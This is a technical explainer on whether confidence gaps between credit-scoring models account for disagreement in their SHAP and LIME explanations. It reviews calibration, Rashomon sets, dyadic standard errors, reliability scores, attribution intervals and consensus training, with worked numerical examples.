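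The researchers trained five language models on three datasets in which people had marked the important words. They ranked the words with four gradient-based methods and scored each ranking's plausibility by how close the marked words were to the top. They then altered the texts with misspellings, synonyms, blanked-out words and other noise. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of predictions made with random units switched off. The table shows the Spearman correlations between epistemic uncertainty and plausibility for correctly classified texts, across all models and methods.

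| Dataset | Original texts only | Including altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | −0.37 to 0.04 | −0.38 to −0.07 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

More uncertain predictions had less plausible explanations on the film reviews but more plausible ones on the other two datasets. The figures for the original film reviews are imprecise because only 62 reviews had marked words. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that models trained on noisy social media posts learn to find the important words even when their predictions are uncertain.

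The number of marked words could also affect the score. If people mark one word out of ten, a random ranking scores 0.29 on average, and if they mark five, it scores 0.61. If people tended to mark more words in uncertain posts, those posts would seem to have more plausible explanations.

In this study, replacing letters with digits and symbols sharply reduced the accuracy of BERT, one of the five models, while its uncertainty rose little or not at all. The same kind of noise caused relatively large changes in explanations from three of the four methods. A bank that relied only on the uncertainty estimate could miss explanations that had become unstable.

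### Why the results differ

| Study | What changes | Uncertainty | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikhina and colleagues | Model | Variance across models | Size of attributions |
| Brunet and colleagues | Model | Entropy across models | Signs of the top features |
| Mikriukov and colleagues | Record | Mostly variance across trees | Order of features |
| Zhu and colleagues | Record | Aleatoric | Size of attributions |
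| Marjanović and colleagues | Record | Entropy under dropout | Match with people's choices |

The studies by Brunet and colleagues and by Shaikhina and colleagues both compare models, but only Shaikhina and colleagues found a fairly consistent relationship with uncertainty. This could be because the studies used different measures. If two models weigh the features in the same proportions but one is more confident, their attributions differ in size but not in sign. The studies also varied their models in different ways. Shaikhina and colleagues trained each model on a different subset of the data, which should make scores vary most where records are scarce. Brunet and colleagues changed random seeds and settings, which can produce different explanations even where data are plentiful.

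Mikriukov et al. and Marjanović et al. mostly measured different qualities, so a SHAP ranking could become less stable as uncertainty rises while a text explanation becomes more plausible. Their data also differ, because noise makes a table of measurements less like the model's training data, while tweets used for training already contain many misspellings.

Confidence alone could also explain these results. Variance across models tends to be higher when the average probability is near 0.5, and none of these studies compared records with the same average confidence but different variances.

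## Testing whether the confidence gap accounts for disagreement

A bank can make the missing comparison with its own past loans. It needs records on which two models have the same average confidence but different gaps, and it has to stop calibration, output scale and rerun noise from creating the disagreement. The test has seven steps:

1. Choose several models with similar loss on validation data.
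2. Calibrate each model on held-out records.
3. For each pair of models, keep the test records to which both give the same label.
4. Explain both models with the same method, output scale, background records and way of filling in missing features.
5. Repeat the explanations to measure rerun noise.
6. Calculate one measure of magnitude and one of rank.
7. Relate each measure to the gap and the average confidence together.

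### Choosing and calibrating the models

Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, took the first two steps on nine credit datasets. He trained up to 20 models on each, from boosted trees to regressions, and kept those whose AUC was within 5% of the best. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random defaulter above a random borrower who repaid. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can't be excluded merely for being overconfident, as it could be under log loss. But 5% is a loose tolerance when the best model is nearly perfect. On one dataset the best AUC was 0.995, so a model could put ten times as many pairs of borrowers in the wrong order and still qualify.

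The bank should include several models from each hypothesis class, because class is a competing explanation for any disagreement it finds.

Cavus trained on 60% of the records, calibrated on 20% and tested on the rest. Calibration usually made the models agree more often. For borrowers in the rarer class, the average share of models that contradicted the best one fell from 13.8% to between 8.4% and 9.8%, depending on the calibration method. But on two small datasets, with only 200 and 264 records for calibration, both the calibration error and the disagreement about labels rose. Cavus suspects overfitting, especially by isotonic regression, which fits a step function to the scores. A bank with few records would do better using a calibration method with one or two parameters, and should also report results for the uncalibrated scores.

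Temperature scaling has only one parameter, the divisor T, and never changes the predicted class, as *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) notes. But *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a dataset on telecoms customers who leave, warns against relying on it for tree ensembles trained with class weights, which make errors on the rarer class count for more. The scores of such ensembles cluster near 0 and 1, and a single temperature cannot redistribute them. Temperature scaling also cannot correct a shift in the log-odds. If the weights multiply the odds of default by 14, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true default rate of 1/15, or about 7%. Temperature scaling leaves that score at 0.5, because its log-odds are zero and dividing zero by T gives zero.

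Platt scaling adds an intercept, which can correct a shift. Cavus applies it to the raw probability p:

calibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^(Ap + B))

This can change the order in which an explanation ranks the features. The calibrated log-odds are −(Ap + B), a straight line in p, so their SHAP values are those of the raw probability multiplied by −A. The features therefore keep their order from the probability scale, which may differ from their order on the log-odds scale. Fitting the same curve to the raw log-odds instead multiplies every log-odds attribution by the same constant, so the features keep their log-odds order. Either version can move a score across the threshold, so the bank should assign labels after calibrating.

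A model calibrated on real applicants may still be miscalibrated on the altered records that SHAP and LIME create. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) found high miscalibration on such records in neural classifiers for tables and images. It reports that fitting a separate temperature for each level of alteration made explanations more robust. Using several temperatures instead of one would complicate this test, because it would no longer rescale all attributions equally, and the order of the features could change along with the confidence.

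Decker and colleagues also prove a limit on how far miscalibration can distort a single explanation, but it is too loose to be useful here. With 95% probability, the average squared error per feature is at most 4.9 plus twice the largest calibration error. SHAP values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the average squared error can never exceed 4.

### Selecting records with the same label

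The third step can remove many records. *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers* (Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki, 2021) reports that classifiers with performance within 5% of each other disagreed about the label of 10.64% to 28.81% of validation records. Selecting records separately for each pair of models, as Müller and colleagues did, keeps more records than requiring every model to agree.

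Selection also restricts the gap. If two models have an average confidence m and a gap g, their confidences are m + g/2 and m − g/2. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, neither can exceed 1 or fall below 0.5, so

g ≤ 2 × min(m − 0.5, 1 − m)

For the bank's models, which average 0.775 on the rejected application, the limit is 0.45. Because large gaps occur only at middling confidence, the analysis has to fit the gap and the average at once:

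expected disagreement = h(m) + β × g + effect of the two hypothesis classes

Here h can be any function of m, such as a separate constant for each 0.05-wide band, and β is the change in disagreement per unit of confidence gap when m is held fixed.

Model A's confidence would be a poor substitute for m. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* describes the same problem in another field. If X and Y are unrelated, X still has a correlation of about −0.71 with Y − X, because X appears in both. The average of the two confidences is uncorrelated with their signed difference if the two have equal variance.

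If SHAP explains log-odds, the bank should measure the gap in log-odds too. When two models both reject, their log-odds are both positive, so the gap is always less than twice their average. Confidence measured in log-odds has no upper limit, but the gap must still be small when the average is low.

Keeping only the records that both models label the same can also distort the comparison. The label match is a common effect of both models' scores, and *Three representations of the Ising model* explains that selecting on a common effect creates correlations between its causes. For example, if two models' scores were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, their correlation among same-label records would be 0.75. In the bank's data, borderline applications with a large gap often get two different labels and drop out. The large-gap applications that remain may tend to have strong evidence,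 such as a bankruptcy, which also makes models agree on the main reason. This could make large gaps look less harmful than they are. Adding the difference between the top two attributions to the equation would help detect this.

### Explaining both models and subtracting the noise

Hwang and colleagues treat the background records as part of what SHAP estimates, so if two models are explained against different backgrounds, SHAP estimates a different quantity for each. The bank should draw, say, five background sets and use each one for both models.

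The test should also check for redundant features. In the audit of telecoms data, a feature that added nothing to the predictions still appeared in the top ten of every importance ranking, because TreeSHAP splits credit between a redundant feature and its source without favouring the source. Dropping redundant features before training, or adding their attributions to those of their sources, removes a cause of disagreement unrelated to confidence.

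Repeated runs allow a correction for noise in squared Euclidean distances. If the runs are independent, their noise simply adds to the squared distance between the models, so the part due to the models is

average squared distance between A and B − ½ (average squared distance between runs of A + average squared distance between runs of B)

For instance, if the average distance is 0.09 between the models, 0.02 between runs of A and 0.04 between runs of B, the difference between the models accounts for 0.06. Each explanation of A should be compared with an explanation of B that uses a different background set, because the noise in two explanations that share a set is not independent. Rank measures have no such formula, but the bank can compare agreement between the models with agreement between reruns of each one.

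### Distances that grow with the gap by construction

Euclidean distance tends to grow with the confidence gap because differences between SHAP totals force a minimum distance. Subtracting this minimum doesn't remove the connection. For example, the squared distance between the attribution (0.40, 0.10, 0.08, 0.02) and half of it is 0.0442. The minimum accounts for 0.0225 of this, but the other 0.0217 is also due only to the difference in size.

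Dividing the distance and the gap by the same quantity, such as the total size of the attributions, can create a correlation between them. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* recounts Karl Pearson's 1897 finding that x/z and y/z have a correlation of about 0.5 when x, y and z are unrelated and equally variable relative to their averages. A positive β for a distance is therefore weak evidence that the models' reasons diverge. To test for that divergence, the bank needs a rank measure, preferably one that gives most weight to the top features.

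### Comparisons that share a model or a record

Ten models form 45 pairs, so 500 records can yield up to 22,500 comparisons. These contain much less information than 22,500 independent comparisons would. If Model A is unusual, it will disagree with all nine other models, and an ordinary regression will treat this as nine independent findings for each record.

Researchers who study pairs of countries face the same problem. *Dyadic Regression* (2019) explains that the outcomes of pairs that share a member vary together, and that ignoring this typically makes standard errors too small. In *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations*, Carlson, Incerti and Aronow (2021) reanalysed six years of articles in one journal. The published standard errors were on average about half as large as they should have been, but 67% of the significant findings remained significant.

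*Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) offers a correction for linear and logistic regression that accounts for the dependence between pairs with a shared member, such as A–B and A–C. Grouping the repeated observations of each pair misses this dependence. The correction needs many members, so it would be unreliable with only five models. The bank also has to allow for several pairs being compared on the same record. A simple check is to repeat the analysis with each model left out in turn. With only two models, each record gives one comparison and the problem disappears, but the result applies only to those two models.

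*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* reports a gap of 0.261 between tree-tree and tree-linear pairs, with a 95% interval from 0.257 to 0.265. That interval results from treating all the comparisons as independent, even though each record supplied ten of them. The study then added a model that lets the average correlation differ between datasets, but the model still treats the ten comparisons for each record as unrelated.

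### How much of the disagreement a gap can account for

Suppose a bank has 200 records on which two models predict the same label. The bank treats a confidence gap above 0.30 as large and uses a rank measure to count how often the models' explanations disagree.

| Gap | Records | Explanations disagree | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| Large | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 68 | 34% |

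Disagreement is a third more common when the gap is large than when it is small. But if all 200 records had the small-gap rate, 60 of the 68 disagreements would remain. The gap accounts for at most 8 of the 68, or about 12%, even if the association is entirely causal. This assumes the two groups are otherwise comparable; a hidden difference between them could mask a larger effect. With so few records, the difference of 10 percentage points is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 24.

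Epidemiologists call such a share an attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = (P(Y = 1) − P(Y⁰ = 1)) / P(Y = 1)

Y is 1 if the explanations disagree, and Y⁰ is what Y would have been with a small gap. *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* uses potential outcomes like Y⁰ to define measures of this kind, and *Graphical comparisons of relative disease burden across multiple risk factors* argues that an attributable fraction needs a causal definition. Nobody can observe Y⁰ for a record with a large gap, so the calculation above uses the rate from other records. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* warns that this can give badly wrong results. For example, the same calculation could attribute heart disease to visiting a doctor.

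Average confidence could mislead the bank in just this way. A gap above 0.30 is possible only if the average lies between 0.65 and 0.85. Suppose the same 200 records divide as follows:

| Average confidence | Gap | Records | Explanations disagree | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 to 0.85 | Large | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| 0.65 to 0.85 | Small | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Below 0.65 or above 0.85 | Small | 60 | 12 | 20% |

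At medium confidence, the explanations disagree equally often whether the confidence gap is large or small. The entire difference between 30% and 40% comes from the third row, and the best estimate of the share of disagreement that the gap accounts for falls from 12% to zero.

### Matching records on both models' scores

A stronger design compares records that receive nearly the same pair of scores. The bank sorts its same-label records into a grid, with Model A's confidence in bands of 0.05 along one side and Model B's along the other. Within a cell, both the average and the gap are almost constant, so any variation in disagreement must have another source. The proportion

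variance of the cell averages / total variance

is then roughly the most that the two confidences could predict in any combination. Cells with few records inflate it, because their averages vary by chance. To avoid this, the bank can calculate the averages on half of its records and test how well they predict disagreement on the other half.

The two models are equally confident along the diagonal of the grid. If their explanations disagree more there than reruns of each model do, the confidence gap cannot be the reason. The bank can then widen the gap while holding average confidence at about 0.775, moving from records that both models score near 0.775 to records that one scores near 0.95 and the other near 0.60. If rank disagreement rises as the gap widens, the average cannot explain that association.

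Another advantage of exact matches is that recalibration preserves them. If a model gives two records the same raw score, they will have the same calibrated score.

Even after matching, the gap isn't random. Records with large gaps may describe unusual applicants about whom the models learned little, and their explanations might differ for that reason. Matching on the difference between the top two attributions and on the number of similar training records would make the groups more comparable. Apicella and colleagues caution that low agreement within a cell is evidence that two models' decisions rest on different features, but not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

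### Rescaling one model's log-odds

The bank can use temperature scaling to change the gap itself instead of looking for records with different gaps. Temperature scaling changes Model B's confidence but not its labels at the 0.5 threshold or the ranks of its log-odds attributions.

Suppose Model B's log-odds of rejection are 0.41, made up of a base value of −0.99 and SHAP values of 0.9 for a short employment history, 0.4 for debts and 0.1 for the bankruptcy. Dividing by one third triples all these numbers. The log-odds become 1.23 and the confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.77, so the gap with Model A falls from 0.35 to 0.18. Employment still ranks first and the bankruptcy last, so the rank disagreement with Model A doesn't change.

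If the bank measures disagreement by log-odds ranks, closing the confidence gaps by recalibration would prevent none of the 68 disagreements in the invented example. This follows from the arithmetic, so it requires no experiment. Training Model B on more data might also close the gaps, but it could change the reasons for the model's predictions. Levine (2006) argues in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that an attributable fraction can only be interpreted alongside a specific intervention that would bring about the reduction. Here, recalibration and retraining could give quite different fractions for the same two models.

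Rescaling is still useful for the other measures. The distance between Model B's attribution and its rescaled version measures how much disagreement a change in confidence produces when the reasons stay fixed, and the bank can compare this with the distance between Models A and B at the same confidence gap. On the probability scale, rescaling can change SHAP ranks, and the experiment would show how often it does. The bank can also repeat its regression at several temperatures. This changes the gaps but not the rank disagreement for each record, so if β is positive at one temperature and vanishes at another, the association depends on how the models are calibrated.

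*Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) studied how confidence affects explanations of single models. It set the temperature of image classifiers to several fixed values and measured the effect on Meaningful Perturbation, a method that looks for the part of an image whose removal most affects the score. The faithfulness of the explanations depended on whether the temperature made the model overconfident or underconfident. Calibration made this method considerably more stable but had no effect on the robustness of most others. The effect of confidence on an explanation may therefore depend heavily on the method.

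Rescaling can also change decisions if the threshold isn't 0.5. If a bank rejects applicants who score above 0.3, halving the log-odds raises a score of 0.25 to 0.37 and turns an approval into a rejection. To keep its decisions the same, the bank would have to rescale its threshold in the same way.

### Which result supports which answer

| Result | Answer it supports |
|---|---|
| Rank disagreement rises with the gap at the same average confidence and for the same hypothesis classes | The gap helps to predict disagreement |
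| The rise disappears once the average is included | Disagreement follows the level of confidence |
| Distance rises with the gap but rank disagreement does not | The attributions differ in size, and the models rank the features much the same |
| Equally confident models disagree about as often as others | Most of the disagreement has another source, such as correlated features |
| The rise appears between hypothesis classes but not within them | Differences between the classes probably account for both the gap and the disagreement |
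| Models disagree no more than reruns of one model | Sampling noise is enough to explain the disagreement |

Some of these results can occur together. If rank disagreement rises with the gap but equally confident models also disagree often, the gap predicts disagreement but leaves most of it unexplained.

A clear result on one dataset may not carry over to another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* reports a mixed model in which the variance between datasets was 0.074, compared with a residual variance of 0.045 within them. One dataset is enough for a bank that only wants to know about its own two models, but a general claim about confidence gaps would need the same test on many datasets.

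## Combining, qualifying or withholding explanations

A bank that finds its models in disagreement about a rejected applicant still has to tell the applicant something. Researchers have proposed more systematic options than the rules of thumb that Krishna and colleagues found in use:

| Option | Disagreement between | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus partial order | Models | Attributions from the whole Rashomon set | Comparisons on which every model agrees |
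| Reliability score | Models | Attributions from several models with the same label | One number per record |
| Attribution interval | Models | Training data, a model class and sometimes a prior | A range for each attribution |
| Consensus training | Methods | Training data and two differentiable methods | A new model on which methods agree more |

### Keeping what every good model supports

*Partial Order in Chaos* explains a record with all the models in the Rashomon set. It ranks one feature above another only if that order holds in every model, and otherwise leaves the pair unordered. It applies the same rule to signs, so it treats a feature as counting towards rejection only if the feature does so in every model.

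Suppose five good models reject an application, each from a base value of 0.30:

| Model | Confidence | Bankruptcy | Debts | Short employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

All five models rank the bankruptcy first. Four rank debts above employment, but Model 5 ranks them the other way round, so those two factors are left unordered. The bank could tell the applicant that the bankruptcy counted most and that equally good models differ on which factor came second. Averaging the attributions would give 0.116 for debts and 0.068 for employment, which produces a complete ranking but doesn't show that the models disagreed.

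Model 5's confidence of 0.80 would not have singled it out, because it lies between the confidences of two models that agree with the majority. Rescaling all of one model's attributions would not change the partial order, so a difference in confidence cannot remove a statement from that order if the models' rankings stay the same.

*Partial Order in Chaos* proves that every relation in its partial orders also holds in the rankings that existing approaches produce. For rankings based on averages, this follows because a feature with a larger absolute attribution than another in every model also has the larger average.

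The result depends heavily on the tolerance ε. Raising it can only add models, and each added model can only remove statements, so a loose tolerance may leave nearly every pair unordered. A tight tolerance leaves the applicant with more statements, but it may exclude a model that scored slightly worse on the validation data by chance.

Searching the whole Rashomon set is also hard. The paper demonstrates its method on additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, for which the search is tractable. For other models the bank would have to draw a sample, which can miss the models that disagree. If a tenth of all good models ranked employment above debts, five models drawn at random would all rank debts first 59% of the time, and 20 would do so 12% of the time. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, by Li, Barnard and Deng, proposes a sampler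 that should return a small set of good models with diverse attributions. Such a set is more likely to include a model that disagrees than a random sample of the same size.

A partial order based on unanimity ignores how large a reversal is. When debt and repayments had a correlation of 0.9, conditional SHAP gave the two models attributions of (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). The partial order leaves the two features unordered, as it would if the attributions were (2, 0) and (0, 2), although "about equally important" would be a fair summary only in the first case.

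### A reliability score for each record

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes a single number instead. The bank takes k models that give the record the same label, explains each one, and averages the Spearman correlation ρ over all pairs of attributions φ:

R(x) = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ ρ(φᵢ, φⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

The study considers an explanation stable enough to report when the score is above 0.7. It recommends disclosing the uncertainty when the score is between 0.5 and 0.7, and advises against treating any one model's explanation as definitive when it is below 0.5. Every record had correlations for all ten pairs of the five models, so the average score equals the overall mean correlation of 0.572, which is in the middle band.

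The study tested the score by calculating it from four models and checking whether the fifth agreed. The fifth model did for 89.2% of records scoring above 0.7 and 34.1% of those scoring below 0.5. The study describes 34.1% as barely above chance but doesn't give the chance rate. It also acknowledges using the same datasets to set the thresholds and validate the score, which it calls a heuristic without statistical guarantees. A bank with different data and models therefore can't assume it would see the same 89.2% agreement.

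The choice of models matters too, because four of the five were tree ensembles. If the four agreed perfectly with each other but each had a correlation of only 0.3 with the logistic regression, six pairs would score 1 and four would score 0.3, giving an average of 0.72, which is high enough to report. Using the same number of models from each hypothesis class would reduce this bias.

The score also averages over all pairs of models for a record, so it does not show how well the bank's model agrees with the others. In the example above, six pairs of models have a correlation of 1 and the four pairs that include Model 5 have 0.5, so R is 0.80. If the bank used Model 5, the applicant would get an apparently reliable explanation that ranks employment second, unlike those from the other four models. Averaging only the correlations that involve the bank's model would give 0.5 and reveal the disagreement.

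The study's worked example is a COMPAS defendant with a score of 0.38, whose case would go to a person for review. One of the ten correlations behind that score, 0.30, was miscalculated. Replacing it with 0.66 raises the score to about 0.42, and the case would still go to a person for review.

A bank that already has several models can compute the score without further training, but a bank with only one would have to train the others first.

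### Intervals for attributions

Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, construct intervals for a scientist who wants to learn about the data rather than one particular model. The intervals aim to contain, say 95% of the time, the attribution that the unknown best model in a class would receive.

The researchers offer three ways to calculate such an interval. The frequentist one starts from a result in learning theory: with probability 1 − α, the loss of every model in the class on n records lies within some εₙ of its true loss. The best model's loss on those records can then exceed the lowest observed loss by at most 2εₙ, so with that probability the best model belongs to

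{ f in F : Lₙ(f) ≤ lowest Lₙ + 2εₙ }

This is a Rashomon set whose tolerance comes from theory instead of the analyst's judgement. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest attribution that any model in the set gives the feature. The two ends are found by training models on a mixture of the loss and the attribution, then keeping the most extreme ones within the tolerance. If this search misses the true extremes, the interval is too narrow and the guarantee fails.

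The Bayesian method needs a prior, a probability distribution over models that describes what the analyst expects before seeing the data. It updates the prior with the data, draws many models from the updated distribution, and takes the middle 95% of their attributions. For neural networks, drawing exactly from the updated distribution usually requires too much computation.

The conformal method needs only the prior. It draws a model from the prior, uses it to generate new labels for the existing records, trains a second model on those labels, and measures how far the second model's attribution is from the first's. After many repetitions, it puts an interval around the real model's attribution that is wide enough to have covered 95% of these errors.

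Marx and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They drew 100 true linear models and generated 100 records from each. For comparison, they explained 100 ridge regressions and used the spread of those attributions as a naive interval.

| Method | Intervals that contained the true value | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 0.25 |
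| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The naive intervals were narrow because the fitted models largely agreed, but the intervals missed the truth about half the time, probably because ridge regression spreads weight over correlated features and so all the models err in the same direction. The frequentist intervals were safe but about four times as wide as the Bayesian ones. The Bayesian method depends on its prior. When the true models came from a distribution with a different mean, its coverage fell to 75%, while the conformal method's rose to 99%.

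The conformal intervals were more useful on some real datasets than on others. Engine displacement, horsepower and weight were clearly important in a dataset on cars' fuel economy, but the intervals for a protein dataset allowed no meaningful conclusion about which features mattered more.

Differences in confidence can widen an interval even when the models agree on the order of the features. Suppose one of the bank's models, at 0.95, gives two features attributions of 0.40 and 0.25, and the other, at 0.60, gives them 0.20 and 0.10. Both models rank the first feature higher, and a partial order would keep that ranking. But the intervals, 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.25, overlap, so someone reading only the intervals might conclude that the order was in doubt.

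An applicant who asks why Model A rejected them needs Model A's attribution, because an interval for the best possible model doesn't explain that decision. The interval could still keep the bank from presenting the reasons for Model A's decision as facts about who repays loans.

### Training a model so that methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, address disagreement between methods by changing the model. They train a neural network to predict well and, at the same time, to give similar attributions under two methods:

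loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss − λ × (μ × Spearman's ρ + (1 − μ) × Pearson's r)

λ sets the weight on agreement, and μ divides that weight between the two correlations. (The paper prints a plus sign before the agreement term, but minimising that loss would make the methods disagree more.) Training requires differentiable explanation methods, so the researchers chose the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and replaced exact ranks with a smooth approximation. The need for differentiability rules out tree ensembles, which many banks prefer for tabular data.

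They tested the method on three datasets with six or seven features each. On housing data with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement on new records rose from 87% to 96% between the two explanation methods used in training. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56%, little better than the 50% expected from random rankings, to 79%.

Higher agreement generally reduced accuracy. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and all the networks remained more accurate than a logistic regression.

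A network trained to make its explanations agree might do so by making them all equally uninformative. To test for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these columns in its top five for 11.8% of records after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training, compared with over 98% by chance. For SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, the share fell from 43.1% to below 1%. The explanations therefore still distinguish useless features from useful ones, but this test can't detect errors in how the methods rank the useful ones.

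The networks also became closer to linear as λ rose. Penalising large weights had a similar effect on linearity but hardly improved agreement, so linearity was not enough by itself. This makes sense, because the gradient and SHAP can disagree even about a perfectly linear model.

Consensus training also gives the bank a different model, which may make decisions for different reasons, so it can't show why the old model decided as it did. It compares two explanation methods on one network, so it doesn't make separately trained networks agree.

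### Agreement is not faithfulness

Agreement between methods is good evidence that their explanations are faithful only if the methods don't make the same mistakes. LIME and Kernel SHAP, for example, both rely on altered copies of a record, many of which describe people who could not exist. A lender could build a model that rejects real applicants by postcode but switches to income whenever a record looks artificial. Both methods would then identify income as the main reason. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite an attack on LIME and SHAP by Slack and colleagues.

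Disagreement between models is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. The attributions of the debt and repayment models are each correct for their own model, but their reliability score is −1. If the bank used the debt model and withheld its explanation because of this score, the applicant would not learn that only a lower debt would change the decision.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tests faithfulness more directly. Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester specifies how the output should change when the input changes, then looks for violations. Here, shifting a feature with a large attribution should change the prediction more than shifting one with a small attribution.

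The researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality. They kept those with a squared error within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine, all tree ensembles. They then explained 50 test records with SHAP and LIME and checked five relations. The table shows how often each relation failed.

| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
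|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature moves the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Models with different top features each respond more strongly to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few pairs |
| Features with very small attributions have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
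| The top two attributions are in proportion to the features' effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

With LIME, nearly all the wine models had the same top feature on every record, but LIME's feature rankings were less faithful on wine than on housing, where the models agreed slightly less often. The rank correlation between LIME's attributions and the models' actual sensitivity to each feature was 0.31 on wine and 0.71 on housing. SHAP gave different top features in 12% of comparisons on the same wine models, so LIME may have hidden some real differences. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really dominates or LIME makes the models look alike.

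The third relation is the most relevant to model disagreement. If a model's top feature were unrelated to its sensitivity, each of the relation's two conditions would hold about half the time and both would hold about a quarter of the time, so the relation would fail about 75% of the time. This is close to the failure rate the researchers found. They conclude that differences between explanations within a Rashomon set often come from the explanation method rather than the models' behaviour.

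This conclusion may be too strong, because correct SHAP values can also fail the test. For example, if two linear models have coefficients of (2, 1.5) and (0.8, 1), and both features of a record are 1 above their means, the SHAP values equal the coefficients. The models then have different top features, but the first model is more sensitive to both, so the SHAP values fail the test. Among classifiers, a difference in confidence could produce the same result, since a more confident model may respond more strongly to every feature. The study can't show how often this would happen, because it used only 50 records per dataset and regression models, which have no labels or confidence.

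### Confidence as a reason to release an explanation

If a bank used a simpler rule and released an explanation only when the model's confidence was at least 0.9, recalibration alone could change which explanations it released. Doubling the model's log-odds, for example, raises a confidence of 0.80 to 0.94, so the explanation would be released even though its ranking of features by their effect on the log-odds stays the same.

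High confidence also does not rule out the problems the bank wants to avoid. The German Credit applicant with the unstable explanation had a score of 0.94, and the explanations for the debt and repayment models differed at a score of 0.88.

The rule would also withhold explanations from the people who could use them most. Someone the bank narrowly rejected may need to change little to get the loan, and narrow rejections have low confidence. Where defaults are rare, most confident predictions are that the borrower will repay, so most released explanations would go to people who already have their loan.

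Deferring explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high has better support, but it also holds back many stable explanations. For a single rejected applicant, the bank can check the explanation itself. It can rerun the explanation method a few times to see whether the main reason changes, and query the model once more with that feature set to a realistic alternative to see whether the score moves.
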